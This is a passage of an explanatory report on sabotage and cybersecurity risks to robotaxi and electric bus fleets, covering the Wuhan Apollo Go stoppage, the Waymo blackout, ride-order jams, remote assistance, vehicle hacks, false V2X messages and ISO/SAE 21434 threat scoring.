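Ruter is building firewalls and a way to delay signals to the bus, so that it can examine updates before they arrive. This is fairly easy with the Yutong bus because it has only one connection between its critical functions and the outside world. Ruter compares today's buses to a car from 2016 and expects the next generation, with more driver assistance and automation, to be harder to secure.

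### Can a secure bus still be a risk?

In response to the Norwegian test, Movia, the transport agency for the Copenhagen region, commissioned the consultancy EY to review electric buses from Chinese and European manufacturers. EY found real but manageable risks and no evidence that Asian manufacturers generally had lower cybersecurity standards, according to Bussmagasinet's *Elbussar cybersäkra men risker finns* (2026). EY attributed the risks to features such as remote access, software updates and driver assistance. Hemmer-Hansen (2026) reported in *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* that many electric buses on Danish roads could be disabled over the internet.

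Yutong now cites the EY review in its defence, and The Straits Times reports that the company received top marks on several measures, including software update management. The review is good evidence against the claim that Yutong builds its buses carelessly, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if a government ordered Yutong to misuse its own access. Security that keeps everyone else out of the update system still leaves the manufacturer with access.

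Weber and Pericàs Riera (2025), in *Connected Vehicle Cybersecurity*, make the related argument that EU law's technical requirements ignore the manufacturer's country of origin. They are concerned about the "privileged access" that a supplier's role gives it, and they want binding limits on certain Chinese and Russian components.

### A manufacturer under orders

In the NIS Cooperation Group's scenario RS_17, a hostile state pressures a vehicle manufacturer in its jurisdiction to use hidden malicious hardware, software, updates or settings to physically manipulate a fleet. In RS_20, the state instead pressures a main supplier, such as a cloud provider or a company that makes control units or sensors. The group rates both scenarios "critical" in impact and "medium" in likelihood. It gives the same rating to RS_82, the malicious update, which it says greatly amplifies the supplier scenarios.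 A coerced company could hide its attack in an ordinary update to avoid immediate detection.

A coerced manufacturer is much better placed to sabotage a fleet than a coerced supplier, because it can build, approve and sign the update, and it runs the servers that send it. A radar supplier, for example, normally has to give its software to the vehicle manufacturer, which can test it before signing. But the manufacturer may receive only compiled code, which is hard for people to read, and may not find a function that stays inactive during the tests.

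Some suppliers can reach a fleet more directly. According to Ruter, experts found weaknesses in a Chinese update platform whose clients include Yutong, and the platform's provider has since dealt with them. Nobody has suggested that the weaknesses were deliberate. But if several manufacturers use the same platform, a coerced provider might be able to reach all their fleets, which would be a common-cause failure across competing brands.

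However, a manufacturer that disabled its customers' vehicles would face lawsuits and might never sell another one abroad. Yutong has a lot to lose, since in 2025 its overseas revenue exceeded its domestic sales for the first time. The NIS Cooperation Group calls the threat of such losses an effective barrier to abuse in general, but an inadequate one for high-risk suppliers, because a government or military could coerce them. "High-risk suppliers" is the group's working term for suppliers whose circumstances raise security concerns.

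That answer is right about the company but leaves out the state's own interests. A government that used a bus manufacturer this way would also damage its other exporters, and foreign operators would soon disconnect their remaining vehicles, so the attack might work only once. These consequences seem a strong deterrent in peacetime, but a much weaker one in a war, when sales to the enemy have stopped anyway and disabling a fleet at the right moment could matter more than the lost trade.

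A state could also order smaller, deniable sabotage, such as an update with a fault like the Jeep's. The manufacturer would apologise and issue a fix within a week, and its reputation might recover.

The group cites no case of a state making a manufacturer disable vehicles abroad, so RS_17 and RS_20 remain expert scenarios. The manufacturers' technical access is well documented, but whether any particular government would use it is a matter of judgement. The group itself seems unsure how likely such an attack is, because it calls the attack a "black swan", meaning a very rare event, which fits poorly with a "medium" rating.

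Choosing a manufacturer from a friendly country makes coercion by a hostile state less likely, but the manufacturer still has remote access. According to Thubron, Jeppe Gaard of Movia told NBC News that any electric bus with online software could in principle be deactivated remotely. Movia therefore wants to be able to disconnect functions in a crisis, for example by removing a bus's SIM card. The bus would then miss its security updates, but a driver could still drive it on its route. A robotaxi without a mobile connection would also lose its ride orders and remote assistance, so the operator would probably have to take it off the road.

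## How can fleet operations and communications be sabotaged?

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu, stopped on roads across the Chinese city of Wuhan and could not move. Zhang (2026) reported in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* that police began receiving calls at about 8:57 p.m. Cars stood on major roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing, and other drivers had to steer around them. A traffic police officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more, according to The Standard.

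Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes how a robotaxi carrying Lu Guanggu stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. Customer service did not answer his calls. About half an hour later, an automated voice in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. Lu could open the doors, but traffic was passing close by, so he stayed inside. The trip should have taken 20 minutes but took nearly two hours.

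Other passengers reached the same support line with varying difficulty. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that one pressed the emergency button several times, was cut off each time, and phoned more than 20 times before anyone answered. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes another who got through within seconds and got out of the car. When an operator's cars all stop together, it has to respond to all their passengers at the same time.

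Police reported no injuries, though Wang mentions videos of cars being hit from behind. Singh reports in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* that Wuhan had more than 1,000 driverless Apollo Go cars, so the reported stoppage involved perhaps a tenth of the fleet. Some of the rest may have been parked or charging, but nobody has explained publicly why these cars stopped and others did not.

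The disruption then spread to companies whose cars were working normally. In April, Chinese regulators stopped issuing new robotaxi licences and told local governments to review safety, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. No company could add cars or expand to a new city. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported in July that the review had ended in late June and licences had gradually resumed. By early August, people in three Wuhan districts could order Baidu's taxis again. A saboteur might therefore be able to hold back a whole industry by stopping only one company's cars, if regulators respond by restricting every company.

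### What stopped the cars in Wuhan?

After a preliminary investigation, the police called the cause a "system failure". That could mean almost anything, including a fault in the cars, the back end or the mobile network.

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the link between the cars and the back end was more likely to have failed than the driving software, because so many cars stopped together. By July, some of the press reported this as fact. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states that the cars lost contact with the cloud platform, which triggered their minimal risk condition and made them stop where they were, but it gives no source for this.

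The explanation is plausible. An automated message in Lu's car gave the network as the cause, and a busy support agent told another passenger the same thing. Both are weak evidence, and the second passenger's screen had shown a fault in the driving system. On 2 April a Wuhan transport official promised to publish the findings. Neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed a cause by late July, and FintecDaily still knew of none on 5 September.

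There is no public evidence that anyone stopped the cars on purpose. Apollo Go had had smaller problems in Wuhan earlier. In July 2024 several cars stopped in the street and held up traffic, and in August 2024 the service paused because of a map fault. An accident therefore seems more likely than sabotage, but this remains a guess until someone publishes the findings. In August 2026 Baidu added hacking to the risks that riders accept when they order a taxi, along with network failures and power cuts. This looks like ordinary legal caution and is not evidence of what caused the March stoppage.

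If a lost link did stop the cars, insiders and outsiders could both cause one deliberately. An administrator of the back end could shut down the service that the cars connect to, or let one of its certificates expire. The expired certificate could easily pass for an oversight, because companies often forget to renew them. Someone at the mobile network operator could cut off the fleet's SIM cards. A stranger with a radio jammer could block the signal too, but only around one junction or perhaps one neighbourhood.

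Losing the link need not be dangerous. Zhu said that the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside instead of stopping in traffic, and a new Chinese standard covers this kind of local fallback. If a car can leave the carriageway by itself, a saboteur who cuts the link causes only inconvenience, but a car that stops on an elevated ring road at night could be involved in a fatal collision.

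### A power cut and a queue of questions

Three months earlier, a power cut had led Waymo's cars to stop in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and disabled hundreds of traffic signals (eWeek, *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*, 2025). Videos showed several Waymos standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights on (Mijares Torres, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, 2025).

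Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains the stoppages. The company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote assistance agent to confirm that it is safe to go. That day the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

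An example with invented numbers shows how such a backlog grows. If 70 agents are on duty and each request takes 30 seconds, they can answer 140 requests a minute. If 300 cars send requests within the same minute, the last one waits more than two minutes. By then the cars at the front of the queue have reached the next dark signal, and some of them send new requests.

Waymo's account is much more informative than anything Baidu has published, but it leaves out how many cars stopped and for how long. It also corrects a comparison some people have made with Wuhan. An industry insider in FintecDaily's article attributes the San Francisco stoppages to a minimal risk strategy, but Waymo says the cars were waiting for people to respond to them. The link to the cars seems to have worked throughout, since Waymo later used it to tell the fleet to pull over and park.

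Nobody suggests that the blackout, which hit a third of the city, was an attack on Waymo, but a saboteur could produce a flood of requests for help by easier means. A back-end engineer might lower the level of uncertainty at which a car requests help. Nobody would notice the extra requests on a quiet day, but on a busy evening the queue would grow. It would be hard to discipline the engineer, because the change would look like excessive caution, and an honest engineer who had just read about an accident might make the same change for good reasons.

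Waymo says it set up these confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and that they worked in smaller outages. The fleet's growth was enough to make them a weakness. Waymo is now sending its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively.

The order to pull over and park is also worth protecting. In December it cleared the streets for emergency vehicles. A saboteur who sent the same order during a Friday rush hour, from the legitimate server and with valid credentials, would strand thousands of passengers.

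### Fifty taxis in a dead-end street

A saboteur can also block a street by using ride orders to send many of a fleet's cars to the same place. On the morning of 1 September 2022, several dozen drivers for the Russian service Yandex Taxi received orders to go to the Fili district of Moscow. The cars converged on Kutuzovsky Prospekt, a main road into the centre, and stopped traffic on part of it for about 40 minutes, according to Engadget's *Anonymous claims responsibility for Moscow traffic jam tied to app exploit*.

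Newsweek reported that Yandex confirmed the attack and said it had fixed the technical weakness behind it. Anonymous, a loose movement of activist hackers, claimed responsibility. Unlike the stoppages in Wuhan and San Francisco, this is a recorded incident of sabotage, but the attackers are identified only by that claim. The cars also had human drivers, who could see the jam ahead and choose not to drive into it.

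In July 2025 Riley Walz, a 23-year-old software engineer, tried something similar with driverless cars. He gathered 50 people at dusk on what he called San Francisco's longest dead-end street, where they all ordered a Waymo at the same time but did not get in when the cars arrived. Waymo charged each of them $5 for the missed ride, according to SFist's *50 Waymos Sent to Dead-End SF Street in Prankster's DDOS Attack* (2025). The company stopped serving the immediate area (Bedigan, 2025) and did not resume rides there until the next morning (Fortune, 2026).

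Walz called this a "DDOS", or distributed denial of service, in which many computers flood a website with requests until it cannot serve anyone else. The comparison is good because the orders were valid and came from real customers, and only their number did the damage. The fees came to $250. It was a joke, but Walz meant to overload the service, so it counts as a minor act of sabotage.

Yandex could repair the weakness in its software, but Walz's group did not exploit a software weakness, so Waymo has no equivalent repair to make. Waymo could limit how many cars it sends to one street, but it would then turn away real customers when a concert ends. Or it could raise the fee for a missed ride, which would deter pranksters but not someone with a larger aim and stolen payment cards. The harm also depends on where the cars gather. Fifty cars around the entrance to a hospital's emergency department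 would be more serious than 50 in a dead end.

Taxi services send empty cars to places where they expect demand, so an employee acting alone could edit the forecast and fill a street with taxis that nobody had ordered. This scenario is hypothetical, and no one has recorded a case of it. Something similar could happen by accident if somebody entered a stadium concert under the wrong date, sending 200 empty cars to the stadium on a night with no event.

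### What can a remote assistant make a car do?

People who worry about hostile control of driverless cars often think first of remote assistance. In February 2026, Senator Markey warned seven US operators in a letter that hostile actors might physically take over an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles" (quoted in MLex, *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators*, 2026).

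The companies' answers suggest a less dramatic picture. Nearly all say that their staff only advise the cars, and Tesla's remote driving is limited to 10 mph. At Waymo, only a response team based in the United States can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). That team also deals with collisions, the police and towing, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If the companies are right, a gang that seized one of Waymo's two centres in the Philippines could give wrong answers, or none, to cars that asked for help, but could not steer them.

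According to the answers collected in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, only Waymo uses staff abroad. Tesla, whose staff have the most power over a car, has none overseas. Waymo's overseas agents must hold a local driving licence but not an American one. The office regards this as a serious safety risk, and it does seem likely to lead to honest mistakes about American traffic rules. It has little to do with sabotage, because a hostile agent with an American licence would be no less dangerous.

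No company would say how often its cars need help from staff. That figure would show how many chances a hostile staff member has to give bad advice, and how much it would disrupt a fleet if staff stopped answering.

### How bad advice could cause harm

Every company told the senator that its driving system would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, for instance, said that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality. This assurance is convincing for an instruction to drive through a wall, because the car's sensors detect the wall, but less convincing for the situations in which cars actually request help. A car requests help when its own software cannot resolve a situation, so that is also when it is least able to check the advice.

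In a case investigated by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, which is illegal because children may be crossing the road. According to Markey's office, the car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistance agent. The car could have rejected the advice. As far as the published account shows, this was an accidental equivalent of sabotage. It is one of the few recorded incidents in which remote advice is known to have led a driverless car to do something unsafe.

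A hostile agent could give the same wrong answer on purpose. It would look like an honest error, and the agent could say that the picture was unclear. But the agent would have to wait for a car to request help, would probably not choose which car, and could endanger only one at a time. Several wrong answers in a week would begin to stand out. Remote assistance is therefore a poor tool compared with the update system for harming a particular passenger or a whole fleet.

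Refusing to answer would do more damage because it affects every waiting car. The December power cut showed what happens when agents answer too slowly, and an agent could cause a little of the same disruption by working slowly on purpose. A saboteur could cause much more by setting off the fire alarm in a centre where half the staff work. A typhoon that cuts the power there would have the same effect, so an operator needs a second centre that can take over, even if sabotage is not a concern.

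The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey discusses latency, the delay between car and agent, at length. Waymo reported an average one-way latency of 150 milliseconds for its US staff and 250 for those abroad. May Mobility reported an average of 100 to 140 milliseconds and a worst case of 500. The office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, and acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote advice.

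A delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters when a stopped car is waiting for a remote agent to look at a picture, since the agent takes far longer to understand the scene. Delay matters more when someone is steering the car remotely. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, enough to reach a pedestrian who has just stepped off the kerb. Tesla, the company that allows this kind of driving, gave no latency figures. An attacker might do more harm by delaying the signal than by cutting it, because a complete loss of contact should make the car stop.

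Waymo has given the most detailed public account of vetting. It says it checks its agents' driving history and criminal record, tests them for drugs when they join and afterwards, and assesses their colour vision and spatial recognition. These are sensible checks on whether someone can do the job, and the criminal record check might also exclude a few people who would do harm on purpose. But most of the saboteurs in CERT's cases attacked after something had gone wrong at work, and checks at hiring can't detect a grievance that develops later or a bribe that hasn't yet been offered.

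Markey also asked about cybersecurity standards, but his office did not compare the companies' answers in any of the five findings it published. It argues only that centres abroad may fall under foreign laws instead of US requirements. The public therefore knows little about how well agents' accounts are protected or whether one agent's unusual answers would alert anybody. Markey has asked the US road safety regulator to investigate, and he plans a law setting standards for where assistants work, their qualifications and the delay, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026).

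### Ten years after the Jeep on the motorway

Remote entry means breaking into the vehicle itself through one of its radio links, whereas the routes described so far use the service roughly as its designers intended. The best-known demonstration took place in July 2015, when security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek attacked a Jeep Cherokee from a house in the St Louis area. The Wired reporter Andy Greenberg had agreed to drive it without knowing what they would do.

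The Jeep's entertainment computer had a mobile connection, and the carmaker had left a service on it open to other devices on the same mobile network. Miller and Valasek used this service to break into the computer from miles away. The computer was not meant to control the vehicle, but a chip connected it to the internal network that carries commands to the engine and brakes. They replaced the chip's software, which let them send their own commands.

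They started with the air conditioning, the radio and the wipers. Then, at about 70 mph, they disabled the transmission, so that the accelerator stopped working and the Jeep slowed down in traffic. Greenberg eventually rolled down an exit ramp and restarted the car. Later, at low speed in an empty car park, they disabled the brakes. They could control the steering only in reverse.

Within days Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles, and the mobile operator Sprint blocked the route that the researchers had used. Sprint's block protected every affected vehicle at once. Fiat Chrysler could not yet send its own repair over the mobile connection used in the attack, so dealers had to install it, or owners had to do so themselves with a USB stick.

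At the Black Hat Asia conference in April 2025, researchers from the security company PCAutomotive presented an attack on a 2020 Nissan Leaf. They first got into the entertainment computer by Bluetooth, which requires the attacker to be near the car. They then set up a connection over the mobile network so they could still reach the car after leaving. They could operate the doors, horn, wipers and mirrors, and turn the steering wheel even while the car was moving.

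The Leaf was better protected than the Jeep in one respect, because the researchers could not simply find it over the mobile network and had to combine several weaknesses. Once inside, however, they could still get from the entertainment computer to the steering, ten years after the problem became widely known. An attacker who had to visit each car in person would also need a long time to attack a fleet, unless they worked in the depot where the cars are parked overnight.

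Other researchers have attacked the manufacturer's systems instead of the car. In January 2025 Sam Curry and Shubham Shah described how they had taken over a Subaru employee's account on a staff website, which let them locate, unlock and start customers' cars in the United States, Canada and Japan. They did not touch the software in any vehicle. The cars accepted the commands because they came from Subaru's own servers. Subaru fixed the weakness within a day of hearing about it. The researchers could not drive the cars, so the demonstration was less frightening than the one on the Jeep, but it reached far more vehicles with far less work.

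The experts consulted by Fortune also expect attackers to target the systems around a driverless car more often than they hijack the car itself. The evidence from private cars supports them. There seems to be no published demonstration of remote entry into the driving computer of a commercial robotaxi, so nobody outside the companies knows how hard that would be. If it happened, the passenger would be unable to steer toward an exit or restart the car.

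### When a genuine sender lies

Some vehicles also exchange messages with each other and with equipment beside the road. In vehicle-to-vehicle communication, a car broadcasts its position, speed and direction up to ten times a second to others within a few hundred metres, and it can add a warning, such as that it has broken down. In vehicle-to-roadside communication, a traffic light may broadcast its colour and the time until it changes, or a trailer at roadworks may broadcast that a lane is closed. These messages can alert a car to danger before its own sensors can detect it.

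A stranger with a radio could easily fake such messages, so each sender signs them. A certificate authority (an organisation that vouches for senders) issues certificates to approved vehicles and roadside equipment, and receivers ignore any message without a valid signature. A car's certificates do not identify it, and it changes them often to prevent anyone from tracking it by its messages.

As with a signed update, the signature identifies an approved sender but does not guarantee that the message is true. An insider here is therefore anyone with valid credentials, such as a driver who has tampered with the transmitter in her own car or a contractor who maintains the roadside units. Such an insider may have no connection with the taxi company, but has access to the message system that the taxis rely on.

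Suppose such a sender wants to disrupt traffic on a motorway. She parks on a side road and makes her car broadcast that it has broken down in the middle lane of the motorway, just beyond the top of a hill. A driverless taxi travelling at 100 km/h receives the warning 300 metres before the supposed obstacle. Its software confirms that the signature is valid, the message is recent and the position is on the road. The hill hides the spot from the taxi's own sensors until the taxi is 100 metres away.

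What happens next depends on how much weight the taxi's designers gave to the message.

| The taxi's response | If the warning is false | If the warning is true |
|---|---|---|
| **Brakes hard at once** | It stops for nothing, and the car behind may hit it | It stops long before the obstacle, but the car behind may still hit it |
| **Slows gently to 60 km/h and checks** | It loses about four seconds | It can stop comfortably |
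| **Ignores the warning until its sensors confirm it** | It loses no time | It has to brake hard from 100 km/h, and on a wet road or over a steeper hill it may not stop in time |

Hard braking is dangerous because drivers behind need time to react. A driver following a taxi one second behind at 100 km/h is about 28 metres away. If she takes a second and a half to react, she travels about 42 metres before braking, so she hits the taxi even if both vehicles brake equally well.

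Slowing gently seems the obvious choice. With mild braking, the taxi slows to 60 km/h in about 165 metres, while it is still 135 metres from the supposed obstacle. After another 35 metres it can see clearly that the lane is empty, and it speeds up again. The false report has delayed one taxi by four seconds.

Because a car holds several valid certificates at once, she might make the warning more persuasive by using them to impersonate a whole queue of stationary vehicles. She could also report a closed road instead of an obstacle. If the back end passes such reports on to the fleet, every taxi in the area may take the same diversion, and one false message could cause the kind of traffic jam that Walz needed 50 people to create. Other cars will eventually expose the deception by driving through the spot where the broken-down vehicle is supposed to be, but a short jam may be all she wants.

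A roadworks trailer can also send a false warning by accident. If a crew finishes its work, tows the trailer back to a yard beside the motorway and forgets to switch it off, the trailer will broadcast a lane closure all night, with a valid certificate and an accurate position.

False messages from credentialed senders have so far appeared only in demonstrations and scenarios, and there appears to be no recorded case of one causing a driverless taxi to crash. One reason may be that taxis designed to drive using their own sensors have little need for such messages. The risk would grow if cities relied on roadside equipment to send cars information about what is around a corner, because a contractor with keys to the roadside cabinets could then send false messages to every passing car.

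## How is the risk assessed, and what do the scores miss?

A company that runs driverless taxis has to prioritize among threats as different as a false road sign, an overheated battery and a corrupt release engineer. Carmakers usually do this with threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), a method from ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for vehicle cybersecurity.

### The steps of a TARA

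Suppose that analysts want to assess the software that controls a taxi's brakes. They would go through eight steps.

1. They list the assets, meaning the things that need protection. One is the braking program, which nobody should be able to alter without permission.
2. They describe damage scenarios, the bad outcomes for people on the road. Here, the taxis brake half a second late and hit pedestrians.
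3. They describe threat scenarios, the ways in which an asset could lose its protection. Here, someone sends the fleet a harmful braking program in a correctly signed update.
4. They trace the attack paths, the sequences of actions that would bring this about. An outsider might steal the signing keys, or a release engineer might simply send the file.
5. They rate the impact of the damage as negligible, moderate, major or severe.
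6. They rate the feasibility of each path as very low, low, medium or high.
7. They combine the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5.
8. They decide on a treatment. The company can avoid the risk by never updating brake software wirelessly, reduce it by requiring a second approval, share it with an insurer, or accept it.

Analysts may also rate an attack's impact before they trace the paths an attacker could take, as in *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023), because the harm doesn't depend on how the attacker got in.

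Breier and Hou (2026) point out in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* that the impact rating covers safety, money, operation and privacy, but only as they affect road users. A company may add categories for its own losses. If it doesn't, a stoppage that ruins the operator but only makes its passengers late could get a modest rating.

Companies can choose how to combine impact and feasibility. The standard includes this example:

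| Feasibility | Severe impact | Major impact | Moderate impact | Negligible impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| **Medium** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Low** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Very low** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### The five feasibility factors

The standard offers three methods of rating feasibility. The most detailed one gives points for five things an attacker needs. More points mean a harder attack and therefore a lower feasibility. These are the example values from the standard's Annex G, as Breier and Hou reproduce them:

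| Factor | What it measures | Points |
|---|---|---|
| **Time** | How long it takes to find a weakness, develop the attack and carry it out | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| **Expertise** | How much general skill the attack requires | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| **Knowledge** | How closely the company guards the information the attack requires | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
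| **Opportunity** | How hard it is to get enough access to the target | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| **Equipment** | What tools the attack requires | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-made 7, several custom-made types 9 |

A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

Some of the factors sound alike. Expertise is general, such as an understanding of encryption, while knowledge is specific to one system. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), a proficient attacker is familiar with how the system's security behaves, while an expert also knows the hardware, the algorithms and attack techniques. Time and opportunity differ too, because an attack may take months to prepare at home but need only a minute beside the car. *Model the System from Adversary Viewpoint*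 (2014) also draws this distinction.

### One harmful update, three attackers

The next table scores the malicious signed update for three attackers. The points are the standard's example values, but the level chosen for each attacker is illustrative, and a company's analysts might choose differently.

| | Outsider | Release engineer | Release engineer who needs a second approver |
|---|---|---|---|
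| **Time** | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a week: 1 | Up to a month: 4 |
| **Expertise** | Several experts: 8 | Proficient: 3 | Proficient: 3 |
| **Knowledge** | Strictly confidential: 11 | Already has it: 0 | Already has it: 0 |
| **Opportunity** | Difficult: 10 | Easy: 1 | Difficult: 10 |
| **Equipment** | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| **Total** | 50 | 5 | 17 |
| **Feasibility** | Very low | High | Medium |
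| **Risk value if the impact is severe** | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Published accounts differ on how many points to give for time. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* gives 10 for up to six months. *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* (Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, 2025) gives 4, which may come from a draft of the standard. With these values, the outsider would score 43 or 37 instead of 50, but all three ratings would stay the same.

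A threat scenario usually takes the rating of its easiest attack path, as in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025). The malicious update therefore has a risk value of 5 because the release engineer's path is the easiest, however well the company guards its keys against outsiders. Requiring a second approver lowers the value to 4. The insider's path is still easier, so spending more on defenses against outsiders would not lower the value further.

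The outsider's path scores 50 only while the keys are hard to steal, so a company still needs to protect them.

Scoring the engineer's knowledge as zero is a modelling choice. The standard reserves zero for public information, and the details of a release system are not public. Applying the scale literally would add 11 points for strictly confidential information, giving 16 for the engineer acting alone and 28 for the engineer who needs a second approver. A score of 28 would make the attack's feasibility very low, the same as the outsider's, because of information the engineer already has. It makes more sense to score what the attacker still has to find out.

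### How much depends on the analyst?

Breier and Hou report that critics within the industry find the points method inconsistent, especially for the window of opportunity, which analysts understand in very different ways. The second approver's effect on the score, for example, depends on how carefully the analyst thinks the approver reads. If the analyst thinks that the engineer could fool a busy colleague fairly easily, and rates the opportunity "moderate" instead of "difficult", the total drops from 17 to 11 and the feasibility returns to high.

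Breier and Hou show that the same attack on the same hardware can get any of the four feasibility ratings. In their example, the attacker uses an electromagnetic pulse to make a control unit accept software that it should reject. The attack scores 27 (very low) for the first person to work it out, given unlimited access to a unit. Once someone has published the method, it scores 11 (high) for an owner who copies it, 15 (medium) for a workshop employee and 21 (low) for a stranger who has to remove the unit unnoticed.

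The standard's other two methods avoid this problem but create a worse one, because they rate every physical attack as having very low feasibility. One is based only on how far away the attacker can be, and rates network attacks high and physical attacks very low. The other uses part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scheme from office computing. Its formula gives a physical attack a score of at most 0.91, and any score up to 1.05 counts as very low. If a depot technician connected a device to a taxi's internal network, both methods would rate the attack's feasibility as very low, even if he opens the same panel every night as part of his job.

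That rating is hard to defend. Breier and Hou looked at 10 published attacks on vehicle components, and seven used a mechanism for debugging, programming, starting, diagnosing or updating the component. Maintenance staff need some of these mechanisms for their ordinary work.

Breier and Hou propose that companies should not credit a component with any resistance to attack without evidence. Until they have it, analysts should assume that the attacker can copy a known method. The proposal covers hardware, except parts tampered with before delivery, but the principle would also work for staff procedures. A company that rates its second approver as a serious obstacle could test this by planting a harmless error in a few releases and counting how many the approvers catch.

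Röttgermann and colleagues doubt that any points system can remove the differences between experts. They compared the standard's method with HEAVENS, an older scheme that doesn't score time. They ran every combination of the other four factors through both schemes and estimated the missing time score from those factors. The two schemes gave the same rating in 189 of 256 combinations and differed by one level in the rest. So about a quarter of the ratings depended on which scheme was used, even when the four factors were scored identically.

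### Motive, deterrence and frequency

A high feasibility rating means that an attack is easy, not that anyone is likely to try it. *Attack Feasibility*, from the software company itemis, says that security differs from safety engineering because attackers choose the path that takes the least effort rather than acting at random. This describes a professional criminal better than an angry employee, who will probably use whatever access he has without considering other routes.

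*Model the System from Adversary Viewpoint* reports that an older security standard, ISO/IEC 15408, expresses the effort of an attack in terms of the adversary's "expertise, resources and motivation". The five factors cover expertise and resources but omit motivation, so a contented engineer and one the company has just demoted both score 5.

The scores also leave out deterrence. The release engineer knows the logs will show which account sent the file, and that would deter most people more than a week's work would. A German railway standard described in *Risk Assessment Graphs* makes a small allowance for the risk of discovery by lowering the feasibility by one level if the attacker has to be on site. This rule wouldn't help much here, because an engineer who works from home under her own name is easier to identify than a stranger who climbs a depot fence at night.

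Suppose two companies each have 20 release engineers. At the first, one engineer in 100,000 attempts sabotage in a given year, so the company can expect one attempt every 5,000 years. At the second, the rate is one in 1,000, or one attempt every 50 years. Every engineer at both companies gets the same score because the scoring leaves out frequency.

There are good reasons for these omissions. Nobody has reliable figures for how often engineers sabotage vehicles, and a car may stay in service for well over a decade, during which its maker could be sold, lay off staff or come under a hostile government. A designer can't control any of this but can make the attack harder. Feasibility is therefore a reasonable guide to designing a vehicle, though a poor predictor of what will happen next year. A manager who reads "high" as "probable" will worry needlessly about the release team.

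### Methods made for accidents

Safety engineers had their own methods before TARA existed. Under ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, they rate how badly a fault could hurt someone (severity), how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would matter (exposure), and whether the driver or someone else could still prevent the harm (controllability). These ratings determine how strict the development process must be.

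Exposure ratings are misleading when someone causes the fault on purpose. A fault that is dangerous only on a steep, icy road gets a low exposure rating in a city that rarely freezes, but a saboteur can wait for ice before triggering it.

Controllability depends on whether the vehicle has a driver. Pavlitska and colleagues applied ISO 26262 and TARA to the same weaknesses of neural networks. They assigned the worst controllability class to inputs that an attacker has crafted to cause a wrong reading, because a vehicle at Level 4 or above has no driver to fall back on. They assigned a milder class to a false obstacle that causes a wrong manoeuvre, reasoning that the driver could possibly regain control, which does not apply to a driverless taxi.

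A part can pass a safety assessment and still be vulnerable to attack. Some safety computers run the same calculation on two processors and compare the results, which catches most random errors. Breier and Hou cite research in which deliberate interference succeeded against such computers, even though they were certified to the highest safety level. An attacker who disturbs both processors in the same way can defeat the comparison, because it is designed to catch faults that affect only one.

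ISO 21448 deals with harm that occurs when nothing has broken, for example because the camera can't make out a traffic light against a low sun. Engineers look for conditions that the system handles badly and try to make them rarer or less harmful. A saboteur can create such a condition on purpose, as in the tests where mirrors made a lidar detect a car that wasn't there. The standard's approach fits this attack well because no part of the vehicle was faulty, but an estimate of how often the condition arises by chance doesn't apply.

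UL 4600 covers malicious physical acts as well as accidental ones. It calls for a written argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe, and a developer can't satisfy it by adding up points. If the argument omits a technician who misaligns a lidar on purpose, a careful reviewer can see the gap. The weakness of this approach is that it depends on the reviewer to catch such omissions.

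STPA-Sec, a method that grew out of safety research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts with the commands that control the system instead of with attackers or broken parts. Analysts ask how each command could be unsafe. Take the order that tells a whole fleet to pull over and park:

- The back end never sends it, and the cars block the streets during a power cut.
- The back end sends it when it shouldn't, during the evening rush.
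- It arrives too late, when the fire engines are already stuck.
- The back end cancels it too soon, and the cars drive back into the blocked streets.

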